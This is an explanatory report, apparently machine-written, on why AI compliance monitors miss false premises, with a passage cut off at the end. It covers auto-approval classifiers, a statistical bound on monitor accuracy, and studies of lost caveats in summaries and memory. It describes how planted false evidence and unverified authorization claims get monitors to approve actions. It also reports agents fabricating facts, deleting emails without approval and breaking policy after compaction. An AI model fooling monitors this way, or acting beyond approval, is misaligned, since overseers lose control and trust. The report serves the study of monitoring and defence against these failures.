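# Why AI monitors that check rule compliance miss false premises

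## What does a compliance monitor check, and what does it take for granted?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A tool is ordinary software, such as a function that sends a payment, runs a command or changes a record. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the function's name and the values to put into it. An agent that handles returns for an online shop might write `issue_refund(order: 4821, amount: 127)`. The program around the model executes the call, and the customer receives $127 without anyone at the shop being involved.

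Companies that run agents give them policies, which are written rules about what the agent may do and under what conditions. An agent can break a rule by accident or under an attacker's influence, so many systems also have a compliance monitor, which reads a proposed action before the agent takes it and decides whether the policy permits it. The monitor can be a second language model or a program that evaluates formal rules. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) also counts a human approver as a monitor, which is reasonable because a person clicking "approve" does the same job.

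*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a monitor works. The monitor keeps a state *s*, a record of the facts that matter to the policy. When the agent proposes a tool call *t*, the monitor holds the call back and computes the state it would produce, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ describes what each tool does. A policy function Π then maps *s′* to Allow or Block. If the result is Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the new state. If it is Block, the monitor discards *s′* and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else. Facts about the outside world affect the decision only through what someone or something has written into *s*.

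### Why a model does the approving

Users of coding agents used to approve or reject each risky command themselves, but people soon stop reading such prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, the company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier that now approves commands blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate also fell with fatigue, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code, but the gap between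 them and the classifier is too wide for that to explain much of it.

OpenAI made the same change in its own coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little harm. A separate reviewing agent judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted somebody. Users had been avoiding these interruptions by turning off the restrictions or writing exceptions so broad that they allowed every command beginning with "python".

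The case for the switch is good but limited. Anyone who read the prompts properly in Anthropic's experiment could have seen that the commands were dangerous. The experiment measured attention, and a model's attention does not fade after fifty prompts. It did not measure how either kind of reviewer handles an action that looks harmless and is wrong only because of a fact somewhere else, such as a refund for a parcel that never came back.

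### The form of a rule

Most rules that a monitor applies have the form "if the facts are *F*, the policy permits action *A*". *F* is usually several facts joined by "and". For a refund, Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, list five: the order exists, the item is eligible, the shop has received the return, the amount is valid, and the agent has obtained any confirmation the policy requires. Each of these is a premise, a factual statement on which the application of the rule depends. The monitor's reasoning, written out, is a short argument:

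1. If *F*, the policy permits *A*.
2. *F*.
3. Therefore the policy permits *A*.

Line 1 comes from the policy, and line 2 from wherever the monitor gets its facts. The monitor itself makes the step to line 3 by checking that the facts it was given meet every condition in the rule and that the action is the one the rule covers. This can be hard when the policy is twenty pages of prose.

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A compliance monitor tests for validity. The argument is sound only if line 2 is also true, and checking the step from line 2 to line 3, however carefully, can't show that.

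A conclusion can be true even if one of its premises is false. The shop might owe the customer the $127 for another reason, such as the item arriving broken. For a false premise to make an otherwise permitted action forbidden, the rule must permit the action only if the premise is true. Rules meant to prevent harm usually have such a condition. In the rest of this report, the refund rule permits a refund only once the return has arrived.

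Solko-Breslin and colleagues use "sound" in a second sense, to mean that the risk their verification calculates never falls below the true risk, given the inputs. Those inputs can be uncertain. If a detector of personal data has a measured error rate, for example, the monitor factors that rate into its verdict instead of treating the detector's answer as certain. This is better than assuming *F* outright, but it still assumes that the error rate is correct and that an attacker cannot change it.

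Working monitors often state their assumption explicitly. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a verifier for customer-service agents in airlines, retail and telecoms, and the verifier's prompt contains the line "Ground truth = tool results". A fact counts as established only when a tool result confirms it, so neither the customer's word nor the agent's is enough. If a tool result contradicts the customer, the verifier accepts the tool result. This is a sensible rule, and it catches the easiest lies, such as "I've already sent it back", but it leaves the tool results themselves unchecked. That matters little in the benchmark *PolicyGuide* uses, where success depends partly on the final contents of the same database that the tools read, so the database can be treated as true within the test. A real shop's database can be wrong.

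Zanolini describes a similar limit in his own monitors, which check whether a proposed payment matches the request and the evidence. If someone has hacked the account that made the request, a correctly formed payment still passes every check.

### A $127 refund

Barke and Murali work through one refund. The agent looks up order 4821, then checks the return policy, and the monitor passes both calls. The monitor has recorded that the user is authenticated, that the order exists and that the return status is "not shipped". It has also recorded that the agent must still verify receipt of the return before any refund. The agent then proposes to refund $127. The monitor blocks the call because the rule requires the status "received" and the recorded status is "not shipped". The agent requests confirmation of the return instead.

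This example is an illustration in an essay, not an experiment, but it is a fair picture of a monitor doing its job. The accompanying diagram labels the value the monitor found "actual", but that value comes from a field in the shop's records.

A variant of the example, which does not appear in the essay, changes that field. The customer still has not shipped anything, but a warehouse clerk has scanned somebody else's parcel against order 4821, so the status reads "received". Suppose also that the shop keeps no other record of returns, so verifying receipt means reading this same field. The agent makes the same proposal as before. The monitor compares "received" with "received", closes the obligation and approves the proposal, and the shop loses $127 without receiving the customer's parcel.

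The agent reported what it found, the tool returned what the database held, and the monitor applied the rule correctly. The monitor's conclusion followed from its premises, but at least one premise was false.

The same weakness produces the opposite error when the parcel is on the shelf but nobody has updated its status: the monitor blocks a refund that the shop owes. Under the rule in PolicyGuide's prompt, the refund would stay blocked until somebody corrected the record, even if the customer protested.

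A human approver might not have caught the mistake either. A person could in principle go and look at the shelf, which a model that sees only text cannot do. But people who accept 97% of what they are shown probably rarely check, so it is unclear how much checking of premises was lost in the switch to models.

### How a premise goes wrong

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives a formal account of when a system may rely on a message. It starts from the idea that a message, like Magritte's painted pipe, represents a thing but is not the thing itself. In the paper's example, an agent helps Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The recorded check may still be true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one. The framework can require fresh evidence before the agent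 acts, but somebody else has to supply correct facts about the domain.

A corrupted premise is one that is false, out of date or stripped of its caveat by the time the monitor reads it. There are four main routes to one:

- The source record is wrong or falsified. A seal against tampering does not help if the entry was false when written: Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made an agent's logging software write falsely in 28 runs, and its integrity check passed on all 28.
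- A tool returns partial or stale data, as when an agent in Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, reported revenue of $32,000 from half the rows of a table whose true total was $48,750.
- The agent invents or misreports a fact. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave a model tool results that could not answer the question, and in about 14% of trials it stated a value anyway.
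- A summary drops a caveat, so that "authorized, but unverified" reaches the monitor as "authorized", the failure that Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studies.

The routes can combine. For example, a truncated table leads to a wrong total, the agent states the total as fact, and a summary repeats it without the query that produced it.

In an open rule violation, by contrast, the relevant facts are correct and in plain view, and the action still conflicts with the rule. The original refund, proposed while the status read "not shipped", is an example. The monitor has all the information it needs to catch this kind of violation, so missing it is a failure of reasoning or attention.

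A corrupted premise also differs from prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in data for a model to obey as though the user had given it, such as a line in a return form telling the monitor to approve all refunds. The defence against prompt injection is to disregard instructions that arrive in data. A corrupted premise contains no instruction. Here it is the single word "received" in a field where that word belongs, so a monitor that ignores every planted instruction will still read it and act on it. Hu makes the same distinction for lost caveats, where the trouble comes from missing information rather than from anything harmful that someone inserted. Anthropic likewise lists prompt injection separately from honest mistakes, such as an agent assuming that a shared resource exists only for testing.

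An attacker can deliberately corrupt a premise without giving the monitor any orders, for example by forging an invoice with a swapped bank account number. Zanolini tested monitors on payment approval and found that resisting planted instructions did not protect them from such attacks. In all but one case, three closed frontier models ignored notes telling them to block correct payments. But the attacks that reliably got fraudulent payments approved placed false facts or persuasive text in the evidence a monitor read, and the frontier models showed the same pattern.

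### False approvals and false blocks

A monitor can be wrong in two directions. A false approval lets through an action that the policy forbids given the true facts. A false block stops an action that the policy permits given the true facts. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, and that the parcel has really come back in 950 of these cases. The numbers are invented:

| | Monitor approves | Monitor blocks | Total |
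|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel has arrived: policy permits the refund | 931 | 19 (false blocks) | 950 |
| Parcel has not arrived: policy forbids the refund | 10 (false approvals) | 40 | 50 |

The false approval rate is the share of forbidden actions that the monitor approves, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false block rate is the share of permitted actions that it stops, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Anthropic calls these the false-negative and false-positive rates, counting a dangerous action as the "positive" case. Both are easy to confuse with the share of approved refunds that were wrong, which is 10 out of 941, or about 1%. That share looks reassuring mainly because most customers do send their parcels back.

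The most important phrase in these definitions is "given the true facts". If the monitor in the table reasoned perfectly and all 29 errors came from wrong or late status fields, a tester who graded its verdicts against those same fields would mark all 1,000 decisions correct. The tester could find the 29 errors only by checking where the parcels actually were.

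## Can a monitor recognise a false premise from the transcript alone?

A compliance monitor usually reads all or part of a transcript, the record of user messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's own text. A false premise sometimes leaves signs there. For example, an agent may quote a delivery date that no tool returned, or the warehouse may have logged a two-kilogram item at 40 grams. Other false premises leave no signs, so no monitor, however capable, can catch them from the transcript alone.

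### Two states of the world, one transcript

When the clerk scans somebody else's parcel against order 4821, the transcript shows the status "received", exactly as it would if the right parcel had come back. The monitor computes its verdict from the transcript, so it can't distinguish the two cases. If the verdict depends partly on chance, as a language model's output often does, the probability of approval is still the same in both. A monitor that approves 98% of the correct refunds with this transcript also approves 98% of the mistaken ones.

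*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that no observer can give different verdicts on two situations it perceives identically. An observer's perception *P* turns each situation *s* into a percept *P*(*s*), and the observer's verdict is some function *g* of that percept. If *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s′*), then *g*(*P*(*s*)) = *g*(*P*(*s′*)), whatever function *g* is. A stronger model or a longer chain of reasoning may make better use of a transcript, but it doesn't change what the transcript contains. Adding monitors that read the same transcript doesn't change this either. An extra monitor gets past the limit only if it can distinguish two situations that the others cannot.

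Monitors catch some false premises, even though almost any transcript would be misleading in some imaginable state of the world. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a forbidden action could have produced this transcript. The second is that permitted and forbidden actions produce every transcript equally often. Only the second implies that a monitor can do no better than chance. Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between, so it helps to measure how much the transcripts of permitted actions differ from those of forbidden ones.

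### The general bound

Take the transcripts that accompany permitted actions and those that accompany forbidden ones, going by the true facts in both cases. Call their probability distributions *G* (good) and *B* (bad). For any set *A* of transcripts, *G*(*A*) is the chance that a permitted action produces a transcript in *A*, and *B*(*A*) is the same chance for a forbidden action. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two chances for any set:

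TV(*G*, *B*) = max over all *A* of |*G*(*A*) − *B*(*A*)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no transcript can come from both. It also equals half the sum of |*G*(*t*) − *B*(*t*)| over all transcripts *t*, which is often easier to calculate.

The limit on monitors follows in three steps:

1. Let *A* be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. Its approval rate is then *G*(*A*) on permitted actions and *B*(*A*) on forbidden ones.
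2. By the definition of the distance, *G*(*A*) − *B*(*A*) ≤ TV(*G*, *B*).
3. A monitor that decides partly by chance amounts to picking a fixed monitor at random each time. Every fixed monitor satisfies step 2, so their average does too.

In terms of errors, the false approval rate and the false block rate must add up to at least 1 − TV.

Suppose the warehouse records each parcel's weight. A wrong parcel has an obviously wrong weight in 10% of cases, and a right parcel never does. Transcripts with a wrong weight then have probability 0 under *G* and 0.1 under *B*, and the remaining transcripts have probability 1 and 0.9. If nothing else differs, the distance is half of 0.1 + 0.1, which is 0.1. A monitor that approves 99% of the good refunds must approve at least 89% of the bad ones. The same calculation for other distances gives:

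| Distance between good and bad transcripts | Lowest possible false approval rate if the monitor approves 99% of permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 9% |

Xu states the bound in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good actions approved and the share of bad actions blocked. Balanced accuracy cannot exceed ½ + ½TV, so at a TV of 0.1 the best possible monitor scores 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The inequality is a standard result in statistics and is not specific to language models. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to software for detecting AI-written essays. These detectors must get worse as AI text comes to resemble human text.

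*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, points out that the bound covers everything the monitor receives, including any reference records. Adding a record can raise the distance only if the record tends to differ between good and bad cases, so a second printout of the same status field doesn't help. Summarising the transcript can't add differences either, and may lose some, because the summary is computed from the transcript.

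The distance also depends on who produces the bad cases. Some of a careless clerk's errors show up in the weight. A fraudster who knows the monitor checks weights will post a brick of the right weight, and the distance falls back towards 0.

### Why a consistent story passes

One natural check on an agent's account is whether it is internally consistent. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng work out exactly what this check misses. In their setting, a language model translates a yes-or-no question into a logical formula, and a solver, an ordinary program, decides whether anything can satisfy the formula. The solver also issues a certificate that another program can check, so the verdict is reliable. A language model then reports the verdict to the user and draws a conclusion from it, and either part of this report can be wrong.

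Huang and Deng compare three monitors:

| Monitor | What it compares | Wrong conclusions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion monitor | Reported conclusion with the solver's actual verdict | None |
| Verdict monitor | Restated verdict with the solver's actual verdict | Those where the report restates the verdict correctly and then concludes the opposite |
| Consistency monitor | Reported conclusion with the restated verdict | Those where the report misstates the verdict and draws the conclusion that fits |

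The proof for the consistency monitor also relies on identical evidence. Suppose the solver finds that a formula cannot be satisfied, but the report reads "the solver found it satisfiable, so it is satisfiable". Because there are only two possible answers, a misreported verdict and a wrong conclusion always agree. The monitor therefore receives the same two statements as it would in an accurate report about a satisfiable formula, and it cannot reject one report without rejecting the other. To catch every wrong conclusion without false alarms, a monitor must read both the reported conclusion and the solver's actual verdict.

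Huang and Deng tested five open models with planted misleading text, and in 295 of 480 runs (61%) the model reported the opposite of the verified result. In 43% of those failures, the model had also misstated the verdict to match its report, so a consistency monitor would have passed them. One of the most effective texts, a note containing no instructions, worked 71% of the time. Warning the models about untrusted text cut the failures to 68, but 47% of these were still internally consistent.

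A monitor that reads only an agent's explanation, such as "the parcel has arrived, so the refund is allowed", is a consistency monitor. If it also reads the tool results, it is closer to a conclusion monitor and can catch an agent that misreports the parcel's status. However, the theorem assumes that the solver's verdict is correct, and a shop's database has no certificate showing that its records are correct.

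Huang and Deng also prove that a perfect monitor exists exactly when the system could work out the right conclusion itself and report that instead. In practice, if a program can read the status field directly, that is simpler than auditing an agent's account of it.

### What imperfect messages can establish

Engineers have long had to monitor machines over unreliable links. For example, messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and drones drop some of their readings. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) set out a logic for such cases in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*. A sensor sends a series of readings, and the channel may lose, repeat, swap or alter some of them. The monitor may conclude that a condition held only if it holds in every series that the channel could have turned into the one received. To apply this rule, someone has to list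 all of those series and check each one.

If the channel may have altered up to *l* readings, a monitor needs to find an event in at least *k* + *l* readings to be sure that it happened *k* times. At most *l* of those readings can be false, so at least *k* are true. For example, if a policy requires at least two warehouse scans of a parcel and at most one log entry may be wrong, the monitor needs to find three scans. For the refund, *k* is 1 because the parcel has to arrive once. If even one entry may be wrong, the monitor needs two entries showing that it arrived, but the shop has only one status field, so the monitor can't be sure.

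A monitor can learn more from two channels with different faults than from either alone. Suppose one channel may swap two neighbouring readings and the other may alter a single reading. If both deliver the same three distinct readings in the same order, the monitor can trust the first two. A swap among the three would put two readings in the wrong place, and the other channel could not match both errors by altering only one reading. The third reading stays uncertain because it may have been swapped with the one after it.

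Ferguson and colleagues call a verdict trustworthy if the monitor would have reached the same verdict on the original message. This standard is so demanding that a shop applying it to a single fallible field would never pay a refund. The results also depend on knowing *l*. If three systems copy one clerk's scan, the log shows three sightings of the parcel, but one mistake in the scan corrupts all three. The framework is pure logic, and neither its theorems nor its examples involve language models, but using it requires a designer to specify which errors a monitor's approval should be robust to.

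### How well monitors use the evidence they have

The bound describes the best possible monitor, and real ones can do much worse. To measure how much worse, Xu built transcripts whose distance is known exactly. A customer asks for a piece of their own personal data, and the assistant replies with either the right value or another customer's. The test covers data leaks rather than premises in a policy, but the monitor's task is similar because it reads a stated value and has to decide whether it is the right one.

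For a distance of 0, Xu drew two values from a pool of four equally plausible ones and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. For greater distances, Xu replaced a share of the wrong values, equal to the distance, with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address.

The nine monitors ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At distance 0 they all performed at chance, which is the best possible result. At distance 1 a 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu then added one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the value was the right kind for the field. The average for the seven models in this test rose from 58.9% to 83.8% at distance 1 and stayed at chance at distance 0.

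These models are old, and a current one would probably notice a blood type in an address field without a hint. But no future model will do better than chance at a distance of 0. A model can say that it doesn't know in those cases, but when Xu offered the option "cannot verify", the models chose it only 12.6% of the time. Instead, Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the correct replies.

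Two frontier models certified that the right and wrong values in Xu's first version of the benchmark were indistinguishable, but a simple statistical test then showed that the wrong value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A model's opinion that a transcript contains no clue is therefore weak evidence that it contains none. False premises in real systems may leave similar faint patterns that nobody has looked for.

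Facts that an agent has made up may be easier to spot than facts it read in an incorrect record, because the agent's own writing might give them away. Mason and Anand (2026) tested this on four families of open models in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They scored each possible signal of a false answer by the chance that it correctly ranks a random true answer against a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, worse than guessing, because they tended to be more confident in false answers than in true ones. Answer length scored 0.63, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70.

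Mason and Anand also prove that a supervisor cannot reward honesty if checking an answer takes more resources than the supervisor has. In their example, the question is about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto, who may or may not exist, and a plausible summary of the study looks the same either way. The proof assumes that true and invented answers look identical, but their own measurements show that the text often differs slightly. The argument therefore applies in full only to the most plausible inventions.

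### A test with misleading medical information

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much trace a false premise leaves. Linzmayer and Elhadad added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option. In the other, it asserted the wrong answer, as in "The correct answer is D", and sometimes attributed this to a guideline or to the patient.

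All three models tested were often misled, more often by the bare assertion than by the fabricated evidence. GPT-5.4 chose the planted answer in 21% of cases after the fabricated evidence and 49% after the bare assertion, compared with about 5% when nothing was added. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it in 63% and 73% of cases, respectively.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, to monitor the output on a subset of 1,153 questions. The monitor received the original question without the planted sentence, and either the model's reasoning or its final answer. It was not given the correct option. It scored how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the decision, and they set the alarm threshold so that only 5% or 1% of unmanipulated outputs triggered it. They also tried a guided prompt that listed signs of a corrupted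 decision, such as treating a claim as established when the case does not support it.

| What the monitor read | Caught at 5% false alarms: plain / guided | Caught at 1% false alarms: plain / guided |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, reasoning | 18% / 41% | 2% / 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, answer | 18% / 32% | 3% / 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | 46% / 78% | 9% / 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b, answer | 9% / 23% | 1% / 4% |
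| GPT-5.4, answer | 11% / 19% | 2% / 4% |

OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's reasoning, so the table includes only its answers. The researchers wrote the guidance after studying the same data they tested it on, so it may work less well on new cases. Even the plain figures show that reasoning can contain much more evidence than an answer. The models mentioned the planted sentence in 81 to 98% of their reasoning traces but in only 7 to 90% of their answers. In every condition, the monitor was worse at detecting the corruption when the text did not mention the planted sentence.

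The table also gives a minimum for the distance between good and bad transcripts, because a monitor's detection rate minus its false alarm rate can never exceed that distance. The plain result implies a distance of at least about 0.41 for gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and at least 0.06 for GPT-5.4's answers. A stronger monitor than gpt-4.1-mini might well raise these minimums.

The task would probably be harder for a compliance monitor than it was for this one. This monitor had the clean question, so it could detect when the model relied on a claim that was not in the case. The compliance monitor reads the false word "received" in a tool result, which is part of the case.

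### Looking inside the agent

A monitor could also read the agent's internal activity as well as its text. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, asked how to get an AI to report what it knows, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, a thief steals a diamond and rigs a camera to show it still in place, and the owner needs an AI that knows about the theft to report it. In 2023 researchers at Redwood Research built benchmarks for a related problem, measurement tampering, in which an AI makes several sensors show success that it has not achieved. More recently, Mason and Anand measured a model's uncertainty over each word as it wrote. This signal scored 0.757 at separating true answers from false ones, better than any feature of the text, but for invented citations the relationship was reversed.

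*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a monitor that reads a model's internals as well as the transcript can do better only on questions that the transcript leaves open. Whether the agent invented a fact may be one of those questions. The agent's internals cannot show whether a clerk scanned the right parcel or the wrong one, because the agent read "received" in both cases and its internal activity is the same. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor needs a source that differs between them, such as a separate record of which parcel is on the shelf.

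## How far does an unverified claim of authorization move a monitor?

Many rules permit an action only if the right person has authorized it. Authorization is then a premise like any other, and it often reaches the monitor as another agent's statement that "this action is authorized". A careful agent adds that nobody has verified this. The transcript then contains an explicit warning that one premise is unconfirmed, which the monitor didn't have in the case of the wrongly scanned parcel. *Silence Is Endorsement*, by Hu, measures how monitors respond to this warning and how often it disappears before it reaches them.

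### Four versions of one note

Hu wrote 40 risky actions that a monitor should refuse or refer to a person unless the authorization is verified. Examples are issuing a $480 refund and approving a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. Another 16 actions, such as restarting a test server that is returning errors, are safe, and a monitor should approve them with or without authorization. Hu left out blatantly harmful actions because a capable monitor would refuse them whatever the note contained.

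Each action came with a note in one of four versions:

| Condition | Content of the note |
|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing about authorization |
| Marker visible | A planning agent's claim that the action is authorized, marked as unverified |
| Marker lost | A bare statement that the action is authorized |
| Verified | The same statement, marked as verified |

If *p* is the average approval rate in a condition, three differences describe a monitor's behaviour:

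- The status-loss effect, *p*(lost) − *p*(visible), is the rise in approval when the "unverified" marker disappears.
- The authorization-claim effect, *p*(lost) − *p*(none), is the rise that a bare claim produces compared with no claim.
- The verification gap, *p*(verified) − *p*(lost), is the further rise when the note marks the claim as verified.

On the risky actions, a monitor that insisted on verified authorization would score 0, 0 and 1.

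Hu tested nine open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two hosted models. The open models had to choose between APPROVE and REFUSE, and Hu recorded the probability they gave to APPROVE. For these models, a figure of 60% is therefore an average probability, not a count of approved actions. These probabilities weren't available for the hosted models, so Hu let them reason first, asked five times and counted the approvals.

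| Monitor | No claim | Marker visible | Marker lost | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (hosted) | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini (hosted) | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
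| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first five monitors approve fewer risky actions when the marker is present. Llama-3.1-8B approves 5% of them with the marker and 60% without it, and Qwen2.5-14B approves 9% with it and 98% without it. The verification gap is at most 6 points for any monitor, so without the marker, a bare claim is about as effective as a verified one.

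The status-loss effect comes partly from the restraint that the marker imposes and partly from the influence of the claim. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the risky actions when the note made no claim. The marker lowered approval to 9%, while the bare claim raised it only 22 points above the starting level. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the claim accounts for most of the effect, raising approval from 40% to 99%.

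The other six monitors approve most of the risky actions even when the claim carries the marker. The most extreme is Qwen2.5-3B, which approves 4% with no claim and 99% with a claim that the note calls unverified. These monitors have small status-loss effects only because their approval rates are already high with the marker and have little room to rise without it.

Removing the marker in this test also removed the name of the agent making the claim, so Hu tried other wordings on three monitors. "Unconfirmed" worked about as well as "unverified", and an explicit warning cut approval to zero on all three. Merely attributing the claim to the requester was less effective, so naming the source is evidently not enough without also saying that nobody has checked the claim. With attribution alone, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions, against 16% with "unverified" in the same test.

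Most of these models are small and old, so the results are limited evidence for a company using a current frontier model. But age can't fully explain the effect, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, has the largest one in the table. Some labels on the hand-written items are also debatable. Cancelling tomorrow's optional design meeting counts as risky and moving an optional lunchtime talk to next week counts as safe, but a reasonable monitor might approve both. The forced choice also leaves out asking somebody, which is the response that suits most of the risky items. The shifts between conditions are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

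### The same notes on other people's test items

Hu also attached the notes to items from two existing benchmarks. WildGuard supplied 754 harmful and 971 harmless prompts. *ATBench* (2026) consists of records of agents using tools, labelled safe or unsafe. Hu used 250 of each and showed the monitor the user's request and the agent's proposed tool call. Here the note attributed the claim to a supervisor, and the marker-lost version kept that attribution. These are the average approval rates over nine open models, with Qwen2.5-32B replacing the smallest one:

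| Items | No claim | Marker visible | Marker lost | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, harmful | 15.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 36.5% |
| WildGuard, harmless | 50.6% | 61.5% | 73.2% | 79.1% |
| ATBench, unsafe | 53.0% | 62.9% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| ATBench, safe | 71.6% | 78.9% | 86.3% | 88.3% |

A bare claim of authorization raised every monitor's approval of harmful and unsafe items, by between 2.5 points (OLMo-2-7B on WildGuard) and 62 points (Gemma-2-9B on ATBench). Even a claim marked unverified raised approval on average. Some of these requests would be unacceptable even if a supervisor had authorized them, such as help stealing employees' passwords through a fake login page.

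The claim also raised approval of harmless items. On WildGuard, approval rose more for harmless items than for harmful ones, so the gap between the two rates grew from 35 points to 43. The monitors became more permissive there but no less able to tell the two apart. On ATBench, the gap shrank from 19 points to 13. This is the worse result because ATBench is closer to what a compliance monitor does.

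The 53% approval rate for unsafe ATBench items with no authorization claim is high, but it needs careful interpretation because ATBench labels whole records, not individual steps. A single call from an unsafe record may look harmless by itself, and a monitor that sees only the request and the call may lack the information to detect the problem.

### How the caveat gets lost

In the tests so far, Hu removed the marker by hand. To find out whether ordinary software also removes it, Hu had five models summarize notes containing a claim marked unverified. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then judged 60 of the summaries. The marker was missing from between 10% and 13% of them, depending on the judge, and missing or weakened in 17%. One summary included the order to reset the chief executive's password and send on the new one "as per authorization", without the marker.

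The models in that average differed widely. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost the caveat in five to seven of its 12 summaries, Mistral-7B lost it in one, and the other three models never lost it.

Memory compressors do much worse. These are models that shorten a message into a note for later use, and Hu checked 50 notes from each of five:

| Memory compressor | Caveat lost | Caveat lost or weakened |
|---|---|---|
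| Mistral-7B | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 90% |

Llama-3.1-8B kept the "unverified" caveat in all 12 of its summaries but dropped it from 90% of its memory notes. The task evidently mattered more than the choice of model. Memory notes have to be short, so models probably drop "unverified" as a minor detail.

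Newer models make the same mistake. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven methods of writing memories. They wrote pairs of histories containing the same claim. In one, the user stated the claim directly. In the other, it came from a source that could not authorize its later use, such as a third party's report. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and method, some memories gave the claim from the unauthorized source more authority than that source had. This happened in 17.8% of cases on average, ranging from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

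The average makes the models look better than they were, because they usually did not store the claim at all. They kept it in 26% of cases, and in about two thirds of those they dropped the limits on its use. When Zhan and colleagues required a simpler memory writer to keep the claim, the error rate was 55.8%. Adding an instruction to record the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement by the user cut the rate to 9.9%. Losing the source information also affected behaviour. Agents given memories without it took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time. These agents were not monitors, but a monitor reading the same memory would have had no more information than they did.

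A similar loss happens in compaction, when a summary replaces a conversation that has grown too long for the model. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the user's restriction. Across their wider tests, summaries kept 17% of such restrictions.

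*Governance Decay* (2026) reports the same dependence on what the summary keeps. Agents broke the policy in 38% of episodes when the summary had dropped it and in none of the 90 episodes when the summary had kept it. The amount lost varies widely between models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 out of three rules against cheating at each compaction, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. The summaries in these three studies lost instructions rather than caveats about claims, but both kinds of loss can affect a monitor in the same way. If "don't delete anything until I say so" is missing from the summary, the monitor has no reason to check whether the user ever gave permission.

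### The whole pipeline

Hu then combined the components in one pipeline. One agent proposed an action with a claim marked unverified, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarized the message, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary for memory, and a monitor judged the compressed summary.

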